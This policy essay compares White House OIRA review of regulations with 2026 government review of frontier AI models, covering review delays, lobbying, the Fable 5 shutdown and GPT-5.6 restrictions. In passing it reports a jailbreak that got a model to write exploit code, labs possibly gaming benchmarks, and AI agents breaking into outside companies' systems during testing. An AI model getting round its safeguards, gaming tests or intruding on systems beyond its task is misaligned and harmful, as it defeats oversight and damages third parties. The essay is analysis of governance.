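| 2014 | 452 | 127 |
| 2021 | 503 | 59 |
| 2024 | 554 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 78 |

Curtis Copeland, a consultant who studied White House review of federal rules for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), found that reviews took an average of 51 days from 1994 to 2011. The average did not exceed 62 days in any of those years, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013). The average then rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. The yearly average has passed the 90-day limit at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) only twice, in 2013 and 2014, and has stayed between 59 and 81 days since 2017.

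Only a rough estimate is available for 2026, an average wait of about two months. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* shows that OIRA finished 52 reviews in January and had about 100 pending, and the estimate divides the number pending by the number finished each month. The same method gives 80 days for 2024, when OIRA began the year with 147 rules pending, ended it with 97 and finished 554. The recorded average for that year was 81 days.

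OIRA now reviews less than a fifth as many rules as in 1991 and takes more than two and a half times as long on each. Clinton's 1993 threshold explains some of this, because it removed the easy cases. Minor rules made up 1,005 of the 1,044 reviews OIRA did in early 1989 and took about 27 days on average, according to GAO's *Regulatory Review* (1989). But the threshold can't explain why the average review time doubled between 1994 and 2000, when the threshold was already in force and the number of reviews was falling.

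### Why reviews slowed in 2012

Copeland interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies, who spoke anonymously. ACUS's *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013) lists the explanations agency employees gave for delays. They said that some people in the White House did not want to issue costly or controversial rules in an election year, that other agencies took longer to send comments, and that OIRA was reluctant to return rules, which requires a public letter giving its reasons. Several former OIRA officials also pointed to a loss of staff.

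The number of completed reviews helps distinguish between these explanations. An overloaded office should still finish about as many reviews as before while its backlog grows. But OIRA finished 43 percent fewer in 2012 than in 2011. Staff losses would have had to be enormous to cause that drop, so OIRA was probably holding many drafts or waiting for someone else's answer on them.

OIRA still seems reluctant to return rules. Ballotpedia's tables show no returns among more than 4,300 reviews from 2017 through 2025. If OIRA won't return a draft it dislikes, it can only negotiate, wait, or persuade the agency to withdraw it, and each of these can take a long time. ACUS proposed that OIRA either return a rule or publicly explain the delay within 180 days of submission.

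The average length of completed reviews is also a poor guide to an office's current performance. Suppose a reviewer finishes nine drafts that took 50 days each, then clears one that had been waiting for 1,000 days. The average rises from 50 to 145 days, even though clearing the old draft was useful. An office that left its hardest cases unreviewed would report a much lower average.

This happened in 2013, after Howard Shelanski took over OIRA and began clearing old drafts. ACUS found that the number of reviews open for more than a year fell from 51 in mid-May to 27 in mid-September, while the published average review time rose. Nearly 30 percent of the reviews that ended in the first half of 2013 had lasted more than six months, compared with only 10 percent for rules submitted between September 2012 and February 2013. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews*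 (2014), 14 drafts had still been under review for more than two years as of March 2014, and one of them, an EPA proposal on reporting nanoscale materials, for more than three.

An agency that reviews AI systems should therefore publish how long its unfinished cases have been waiting, as well as its average review time. The share of late decisions is also useful. The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* reports that 68 reviews ran past 90 days in 2010 and 133 in 2012. Based on Crews's totals, the share rose from 10 to 31 percent.

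### Time that nobody counts

These figures start on the day of formal submission. Some officials told Copeland that they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule, and that OIRA sometimes gave it only if the agency accepted every change OIRA had requested. Delays of months were common before submission, and one lasted more than a year. Some agency leaders refused to take part in informal reviews because the changes made in them never become public.

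ACUS wanted the agency to decide when to submit and the review clock to start once a complete package arrived, but it still supported early talks. An office that approved AI systems could also hold early talks, as long as it recorded the date it first discussed each system with the sponsor.

OIRA's formal review is a small part of the time it takes to make a regulation. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) estimates that it accounts for 3 to 9 percent of the total for economically significant rules, depending on the year, and 5.8 percent on average. If a 60-day review is 5.8 percent of the process, the whole process takes nearly three years, and abolishing the review would shorten it by only two months.

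An AI tool can be much quicker to prepare. If an agency takes four months to buy, set up and test one, and a review then takes 78 days, the review makes up about 39 percent of the time to launch. A delay that regulators barely notice would therefore add a lot to the time it takes to launch software, whatever a month of the tool's benefits is worth.

### A fast lane for repealing rules

In October 2025, OMB set review limits of 28 and 14 days for deregulatory actions. Both are shorter than the average review in 1991, which took 29 days and was the fastest year in Crews's table. OMB justified the limits by citing "ossification", a term legal scholars use for procedure that piles up until agencies can hardly act. It kept the right to take longer over actions that are technically complex, deregulate whole sectors, or are likely to end up in court.

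The fast lane saves time partly by giving OIRA less to review. When agencies deregulate, they may presume that several older requirements don't apply, including consultation with states and tribes and analysis of effects on the energy supply. If they consider a rule unlawful on its face, OMB tells them to repeal it without public comment. Drafts that add a protection get neither shortcut and are still subject to the 90-day review limit.

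It's too early to tell how well the lane works, because most of the 2025 reviews ended before it had any effect. That year's figures are also hard to interpret. Economically significant rules took 40 days on average, the shortest time since 2009, and all other rules took 89. But the Biden administration had used a different label for its largest rules, so OIRA's database counts every review that finished in January 2025 as not economically significant. Those reviews included 71 of the 86 drafts that agencies withdrew that year. The gap between 40 and 89 days is therefore partly a result of the change of government.

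### Why a small cut in staff can double the wait

OIRA has lost a large share of its staff since 1981. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, which follows OIRA closely, puts the loss at about 50 percent. According to the Mercatus Center, President Obama's jobs council also said in 2011 that the office had shrunk by half. The Congressional Research Service's count of posts implies a smaller loss of 39 percent by 2023. The average wait has more than doubled over the same period, but many other things also changed.

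Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, analyzed more than 22,000 regulations that OIRA had reviewed. They found that reviews took longer when OIRA was short of staff and had more work, and that politics mattered as well. Staffing levels were not set at random, so something else could have caused both the shortages and the delays. But the result is what we would expect, since fewer people with more to review should take longer.

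Suppose an office can complete ten reviews a month if it always has one to work on. Submissions arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in months, is:

> 1 ÷ (monthly capacity − monthly submissions)

With eight submissions a month, the average is half a month. With 9.5 it is two months, and with 9.9 it is ten. The office loses capacity whenever it runs out of work, since it can't save an idle week for later, and when it has almost no slack it takes a very long time to recover from a busy spell. (The ten-month figure is where the average would settle eventually, which would take far longer than any presidency.)

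Cutting staff has the same effect. If submissions stay at eight a month and capacity falls from ten to nine, the average wait doubles from half a month to a month. If capacity falls to 8.5, the wait is two months. So an office can lose 10 or 15 percent of its staff, seem to be coping, and then fall badly behind when submissions rise a little. Unlike the reviewers in the model, real reviewers can rush when the backlog grows. That shortens the wait but lowers the share of problems they catch, and nobody measures that share.

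Giving some submissions priority mostly makes the others wait longer. If the office that can review ten submissions a month and receives 9.5 gives priority to half of them, their average time drops from two months to about nine days, while the rest take an average of 3.7 months. The overall average is still two months. Bolton and colleagues found that the President had trouble speeding up even his priority rules when OIRA was short of capacity. That is a bad sign for the 28-day limit, since OIRA took on the independent agencies' rules in the same year without extra staff. In May 2025 it finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982.

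Central review can also shorten waits by pooling reviewers, an argument its defenders rarely make. Suppose ten agencies each have one reviewer of AI systems, who takes a month on average to finish a review and receives an average of 0.8 submissions a month. The average wait, including the review itself, is five months. If the ten reviewers worked from a single shared list, it would be about 1.2 months, because no reviewer would sit idle while a colleague had a backlog. This works only if reviewers can handle each other's cases. OIRA's desk officers specialize by agency, so OIRA gets only part of this reduction, and a reviewer who knew nothing about disability benefits would be slow on the benefits tool from the earlier example.

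Hiring is one way to create spare review capacity. ACUS also suggested borrowing staff from the agencies. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness would have agencies do the initial review and OIRA act as a last resort, which would free far more time but make the review much less central.

### What the nine months for a form consist of

The wait for paperwork clearance comes mostly from agencies' own procedures and fixed legal periods. The two comment periods take three months, and OIRA can add a fourth month if it uses all the time it has to decide.

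That leaves two to six of the usual six to nine months for drafting, internal approvals and answering comments. Some of this time is unavoidable, since someone has to read the comments and fix the form. But a faster OIRA could save a month at most, while an agency with several layers of managers might save more by removing a few layers. Extra staff at OIRA would not shorten the 60-day comment period, because that wait isn't caused by a backlog.

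A sponsor of an AI system could face the same mixture. If its own lawyers, privacy office, security office and AI board each took three weeks in turn, 12 weeks would pass before a central reviewer saw anything. If all four reviewed the system at the same time, this would fall to three weeks, as long as none needed another's answer first.

### Approval times and the life of a model

Most commercial AI reaches agencies through the cloud, and cloud services generally need a security authorization under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Authorization commonly took a year or more under the original process, which relied on long written security plans. In 2025, the General Services Administration, which runs the program, began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, intended to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks.

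If an AI tool can be out of date within four months, as Pahlka thinks, an authorization process that takes a year could span three generations of models. The agency would have to launch an old model or swap in one that the reviewers had never seen. Authorizing the platform that hosts the models avoids much of this problem, because the platform's security depends mainly on who can access the data and how the provider protects it, and those change more slowly than the models do.

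A secure platform can still host a model that misreads medical files, so the agency must also test the model for the job. The agency waits 15 months if three months of testing follow a year of security work, but 12 if the testing happens during that year. If it tests too early, the provider may replace the model before the platform is ready, so the best time to test is probably near the end of the security work, on the version the agency will use.

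There appears to be no public record of how long agency AI boards take to decide, so their times can't be compared with OIRA's. An agency could start one with little effort by logging when a sponsor submits a system, when the file moves from one office to another, and when the board decides. ACUS found that OIRA's delays had several causes involving several offices, and a log like this would show which office was holding the file.

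### Using AI to speed up review

AI may also shorten the reviews themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is using it to take months off licensing reviews, according to Basia Sall, the commission's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). She has firsthand knowledge but also helps run the AI program. Speed is easy to observe, but it could take many years to learn whether reviewers had missed a flaw in a reactor application.

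Suppose an office receives 9.5 applications a month. If AI helped it raise its capacity from 10 reviews a month to 11, the average wait would fall from two months to about three weeks. But if AI also helped sponsors submit 10 percent more applications, the wait would climb back to 1.8 months, and reviewers would have more pages to read for almost no gain in speed.

How much accuracy a reviewer should give up for speed depends on which systems it reviews. In the earlier invented example, where the office reviews every system, cutting the delay by a month is worth $0.76 million, the same as raising the catch rate by 9.5 percentage points. An AI assistant that saved a month but lowered the catch rate from 40 to 35 percent would be worth using. When the office reviews only the riskiest 20 systems, a month is worth two points, so the same assistant would do more harm than good.

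A review body could test whether AI saves time without weakening its reviews by having two groups of staff examine the same past applications, some with known faults, with only one group using AI. The test would need to record how long each group took and which faults it found. Some of the faults would need to be ones the AI had missed, to show whether staff still check for themselves when the AI finds no problems.

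## Political and industry influence, from OIRA to frontier models

While a draft rule waits at OIRA, people who want it changed have time to press their case. This pressure may be one source of the reviewer bias in the worked calculation. Researchers can study it using OIRA's public log of its meetings with outsiders.

### Who comes to see OIRA

Croley (2003), in *White House Review of Agency Rulemaking*, studied OIRA's log of meetings with outside groups during the Clinton years. Companies and trade associations attended far more often than groups representing the broad public. Rules discussed at a meeting were more likely to change during review than other rules. But Croley found no clear sign that the chance of a change depended on which kind of group attended, so he stopped short of calling the office captured.

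The Center for Progressive Reform did a similar count for the next decade in *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011). From October 2001 to June 2011, OIRA held 1,080 meetings, at which outsiders made 5,759 appearances. Industry accounted for 65 percent of the appearances and public-interest groups for 12 percent. Rules discussed in meetings were 29 percent more likely to change than other rules. The center opposes White House review, but its figures come from OIRA's own records. OIRA accepts nearly every meeting request, so the imbalance reflects who asks, and a company facing large costs from a rule has more reason to ask than a member of the public who would gain a little from it.

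The strongest statistical study is *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), which covers more than 1,500 regulations. Rules were more likely to change during review if interest groups had lobbied on them. This held when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. Haeder and Yackee also describe cases in which a group's request seems to have ended up in the final regulation.

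These results are hard to interpret because lobbyists don't choose rules at random. Suppose OIRA changes 90 percent of controversial rules and 60 percent of routine ones, whether or not anyone lobbies. If business groups lobby on 50 of 100 controversial rules and 10 of 100 routine ones, OIRA will change 85 percent of the lobbied rules and 71 percent of the others, even though lobbying had no effect. Haeder and Yackee used a model that first estimates which rules attract lobbying and then estimates the effect of lobbying. That reduces the problem, but it can't correct for factors nobody recorded, such as how badly an agency had drafted the rule.

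A change that a company asked for may still improve a rule, since companies sometimes spot real mistakes. Driesen found that OIRA weakened 24 of 25 rules, which suggests that many changes favored industry, but he didn't trace them to lobbying. Together, the studies make it likely that business has some influence through OIRA, but they don't show how much or whether the public ended up worse off.

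### Stalled questions to the oil companies

An older case shows how a reviewer can help an industry without refusing anything. Before the Paperwork Reduction Act, the 1942 Federal Reports Act required agencies to clear their questionnaires with the President's budget office. That office consulted a company-funded business advisory council about the burden of proposed forms, so firms under investigation could comment on the questions the government wanted to ask them.

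In the early 1970s, members of Congress blamed this process for stalling investigations of the oil industry, including work by the Federal Trade Commission. In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, Congress added a provision to the Alaska oil pipeline law that moved review of the independent regulatory agencies' forms from OMB to GAO, which works for Congress. GAO had 45 days to advise on burden and duplication, but each regulatory agency made the final decision on whether it needed the information.

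The Paperwork Reduction Act put these agencies back under OMB review in 1980 but let them override a disapproval by majority vote. This safeguard adds little burden. An agency that votes to override has to defend its questions in public, and a reviewer that can be overridden has less reason to stall.

### Capture or presidential control

Many defenders of OIRA think political influence is the purpose of review. They argue that voters elect a president partly to direct the agencies, so an office that changes rules to match the President's program is doing its job. Before she joined the Supreme Court, Kagan (2001) argued in *Presidential Administration* that presidential direction makes the bureaucracy more accountable because voters know whom to blame. On this view, the October 2025 fast lane for repealing rules is legitimate even if industry likes it, because the White House announced it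 openly and voters can reward or punish the President for it.

Industry capture differs from presidential control because the decision serves a group that nobody elected. If the President is in control, OIRA's changes should follow his stated priorities and shift when a new party takes office. If an industry has captured the office, the same firms should do well under both parties, including on rules the President has never mentioned. If OIRA's broad workload protects it from capture, as one theory holds, this second pattern should be rare.

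In practice, the evidence for industry capture and for presidential control overlaps. Industry dominated the meetings under both Clinton and his successors, which fits capture, but companies may have had more to say under every president. A president may also share an industry's views or owe it favors, in which case both explanations predict the same result. Even real presidential control doesn't guarantee safety. If a reviewer delays a costly rule until after an election for political reasons, the people it would protect go without that protection in the meantime.

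These distinctions are harder to apply to the review of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The sponsors are a handful of companies that deal directly with the President's staff, and nobody publishes a log of these contacts.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order addresses the risk of hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

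Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

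The program is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That statement applies only to that section, and a later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the order didn't rule out using some other law to keep a model off the market.

Officials reportedly cut the review period from a planned 90 days to 30 to win over the industry. But the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* also points out that the order sets no deadline for releasing it to everyone else and doesn't define a trusted partner.

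### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released two models on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred the company from giving access to either model to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

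According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should block. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's researchers had found one for Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own.

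Almost everything published about the danger comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight other models the company names, including two from OpenAI and one from a Chinese developer, could write the same exploit code.

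Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CyberScoop expects the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not published its own findings.

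The controls lasted 18 days, until June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people used Fable 5 and each lost ten cents a day by using the next-best model instead. The 18-day wait would have cost them $180 million. The order would have been worth that if it had a 1 percent chance of preventing an $18 billion cyberattack. That is plausible for a model that gives attackers something new, but not for a technique that eight other models can match, because attackers could use one of those instead.

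Officials could not have known on the first evening whether the jailbreak was minor or the first sign of something worse, so a short suspension while CAISI ran the same requests on other models would have been easy to defend. The rest of the 18 days needs explaining. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. That condition was separate from the jailbreak, and Anthropic could do nothing to meet it.

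### GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter, OpenAI held back most of the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. The White House's cyber director and science office had asked the company to limit the release to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

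The stated concern was again hacking. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. About 20 companies got access on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and had expected a staggered release, but not approval of each customer.

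OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports the company's own tests. The most powerful version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged it to be below its "critical" threshold. The company objected to making government approval of customers permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

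CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration gave the go-ahead for a wide release on July 7, and it mentions no fault found in the tests. A White House official objected to the word "approval" and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, so most users waited 13 days.

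Both waits were far shorter than the average OIRA review. But AI companies overtake each other within months, so for users who depend on having the best model, two or three weeks is a noticeable part of the time before the next one comes out.

### A framework nobody may copy

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced on August 3 that it had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House would not publish the finished framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

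Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended a briefing the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30 days, companies must limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Several officials will take part in the review, so no single office can be held responsible. The government also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible.

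People at the briefing could not scan or photograph the document. A month later they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One person there said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know one when they made it. Companies that weren't invited may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining, Semafor reported.

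Like the earlier steps, the framework cites cyber risk, but it would not have prevented that summer's best-known incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them before release. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into other companies' systems three times, according to Fortune (2026). A review of a nearly finished model comes too late to prevent such accidents, and the framework has no process for reporting them to the public.

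Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's text on September 1. It argued that the process has no legal basis and lets the executive branch choose which companies may release their products (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the free-market R Street Institute.

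On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. One was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's reasons for withholding it included Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's explanation in August.

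It is unknown how long users have waited under the framework or what its reviews have found. The government hasn't published a list of the models it has examined.

### The September accord

On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the President that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers frontier AI safety in general, a much wider subject than the hacking risk behind the June order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence,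 Safety Promises*).

On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by December 31, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

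No users have had to wait because of the accord, and it has produced no findings yet. Auditors can't stop a release, so the accord isn't a form of pre-approval. It could still be useful if the auditors get full access and publish what they find. But each company hires its own auditors, as Canadian departments do with their peer reviewers.

### Cyber risk, a license without law, or retaliation

The administration defends the June order by arguing that Anthropic left it no choice. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release. The general worry was reasonable, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better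 at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. The break-ins that became public in July showed that such skills can do damage.

The case for restricting these particular releases is weaker. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that two security evaluations found Chinese AI systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model keeps it from defenders while attackers use other models. David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access would undercut his strategy for winning the race with China. The government may have had classified evidence that would answer these objections, but outsiders can't tell.

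Critics of several political persuasions describe the result as a licensing system that Congress never passed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a license. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the controls on Anthropic frightened OpenAI into accepting its own limits two weeks later. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and its main concern is how a president could use the power in secret. For example, a president could name his own party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party.

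The legal basis for the June controls is uncertain. Export law was written for things that leave the country, but when a foreigner queries a model on an American server, the software stays on that server. On June 23 an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Nine months earlier, Mark and Scher (2025) had concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that the government could probably require approval of AI models without violating the Constitution, but Congress would have to pass a law first.

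The third reading is that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. A senior Pentagon official had called Anthropic's chief executive a liar with a "god-complex". Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or hostility had motivated the shutdown.

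Two weeks later, officials restricted OpenAI over the same kind of risk, even though they were on better terms with it, which counts against this reading. However, OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic got a legal order after its launch and kept none. The published facts fit hostility toward Anthropic, but they also fit a response to OpenAI agreeing to wait and Anthropic having refused to pause.

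Industry influence is a fourth possibility, and it can coexist with the others. The three leading labs commented on rules that their smaller rivals have never seen, much as the business council once commented on forms its members would have to fill in. Just Security argues that a system of private deals suits the biggest companies because they have the best access to the White House. Rasser similarly points to June, when one company's unverified claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He wants Congress to create a review agency with protections against capture.

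The charge of licensing without law is the best supported of these readings because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The government controlled who could use two companies' models, under no published standard. Whether it acted out of caution or spite, the companies had the same difficulty finding out what would satisfy it.

### What a standard, reasons and an appeal would change

OIRA's process has many faults, but it gives sponsors and outsiders things that the review of frontier models doesn't.

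| | OIRA review of regulations | Review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for what needs review | Published | Classified |
| Time limit | 90 days, extendable | Up to 30 days of government access, with no date for public release |
| Meetings with outsiders | Public log | No public log |
| Reasons for a refusal | Written explanation to the agency | None in the June 12 letter, according to Anthropic |
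| Disagreements | The agency's head can go to the President | No set route, though customers and companies can sue |

With a published standard, Anthropic and Amazon could have checked the jailbreak before anyone called a cabinet secretary. Anthropic has proposed a standard that scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic has an interest in this standard, because the jailbreak of its own model would score low on the first criterion. But the government could adopt the four criteria and set its own passing scores.

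If the government publishes its standard, companies can train their models to pass a known test. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned Axios that labs might game the benchmarks. The government can reduce this risk by publishing the criteria and the passing score while keeping the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. Some details of what makes a model dangerous should probably stay classified, but the government doesn't need to keep secret whether a company must submit its model or what happens on day 31.

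Written reasons would help most in a case like Fable 5. If the Commerce Department had named the jailbreak in its letter, Anthropic could have started on the right fix that evening and offered a narrower remedy, such as blocking all security-related requests until the new classifier was ready, which would have let users keep the model for everything else. Reasons would also make retaliation easier to detect, because outsiders could check whether the same facts had led to the same treatment of other companies.

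An appeal would help less than its supporters hope unless it were very fast. Few courts would have ruled within 18 days, and a company that expects clearance in two weeks has little reason to sue the office that will review its next model. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A small panel with security clearances that had to decide within, say, five working days would work better. Making an emergency order expire after a week or two unless the government showed its evidence to a judge would also work better, and would put the burden of acting on the reviewer.

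Several proposals would put some of this into law. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to courts and a possible override by Congress. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute, and OpenAI wants a repeatable process. The companies' support calls for some caution, because established firms can afford a formal process more easily than new ones.

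None of these measures would take politics out of the decision. OIRA publishes its tests and deadlines, and presidents still use it to pursue their programs. But Croley, Haeder and Yackee could study lobbying there only because the office records who visits. The public knows about contacts over frontier models, such as Jassy's report to the Treasury Secretary and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's early June meetings at the White House, because companies and reporters disclosed them. A log of meetings, requests and decisions would cost almost nothing. With so few releases a year, it would take a long time to reveal a statistical pattern of favoritism, so written reasons for each decision would be more useful at first.

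## How agencies avoid or shape central review

Companies can lobby OIRA over a draft rule, but the agency that wrote it has more influence because it decides what to send, when to send it and how to describe it. Strategic submission means making those choices to escape or weaken review. When a rule escapes review, so do its risks. The worked calculation used an invented figure of 20 percent for the share of AI systems that sponsors divert around review. OIRA's record gives some idea of what a realistic figure might be.

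In *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review*, Nou (2013) compares agencies with trial judges, who dislike having a higher court overturn their decisions. A reversal at OIRA can undo years of gathering data, consulting outsiders and settling arguments inside the agency. An agency that expects the White House to disagree with it therefore has reason to choose a route that makes disagreement difficult. Nou, who used to work at OIRA, offers theory and examples but does not estimate how often agencies do this.

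### Staying out of review

A rule that would cost $150 million a year needs a full economic analysis, but if the agency splits it into two $75 million rules, neither crosses the $100 million line. Richard Belzer, an OIRA economist from 1988 to 1998, stated in a court case that he had often seen agencies try this. An agency can also lower its estimate by relying on the studies that predict the smallest effects. Donald Arbuckle, OIRA's acting head under Clinton and George W. Bush, remembered the EPA as especially good at this, according to *OIRA Avoidance*, an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review* (2011).

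The $100 million threshold has mattered less since 1993, because OIRA can now call in a rule below it that raises novel issues. But OIRA has to notice the rule first. In December 2011 the Agriculture Department issued a rule requiring its contractors to certify that they, their subcontractors and their suppliers were obeying all labor laws. A false certification could bring legal liability. The department labeled the rule "not significant", possibly in good faith, so OIRA didn't review it. The department also used a procedure that lets a rule take effect without prior public comment unless someone objects. The US Chamber of Commerce objected, arguing that the rule raised novel issues and that OIRA should have reviewed it.

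Agencies can also issue guidance instead of writing a rule. Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law. It isn't legally binding, but a company that needs the agency's approval for its next product will probably follow it. In July 2013 the Internal Revenue Service used a bulletin to postpone reporting duties and payments that the Affordable Care Act imposed on employers. The agency took no public comment and published no economic analysis, according to the Mercatus Center's *Confronting the Problem of Stealth Regulation*.

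The Mercatus Center also found 421 final guidance documents that the FDA had issued since President Bush ordered agencies to submit significant guidance to OIRA in 2007. OIRA's website listed only one FDA notice as reviewed in that time. The FDA's database doesn't sort documents by economic effect, so most of the 421 may have been too minor to need review. By contrast, Heinzerling, who had dealt with OIRA from inside the EPA, writes that OIRA alone decides what is significant and that many guidance documents and policy statements end up at OIRA.

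### Shaping the review

An agency that has to submit a rule can still leave OIRA little time to examine it. When a state or an advocacy group sues an agency for failing to regulate, the agency may settle by agreeing to issue a rule by a court-enforced deadline. The Mercatus Center suspects some agencies of welcoming such lawsuits, though it thinks the practice is limited to certain offices. A tight deadline doesn't prove bad faith, because Congress sets many of them itself.

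Agencies can also submit many rules in a president's last months, when OIRA is distracted. This may not help much, since OIRA reviewed the Bush administration's last-minute rules no faster than others.

Vague drafting makes a rule harder to assess. In 1988 the Department of Health and Human Services was writing a rule to keep federally funded family planning programs separate from abortion providers. After commenters told the department that it had to analyze the costs, it replaced its fixed requirement for separation with a test that weighed many factors, then argued that the costs were too speculative to estimate. The Reagan administration favored this rule, so an agency that avoids review isn't always defying the President.

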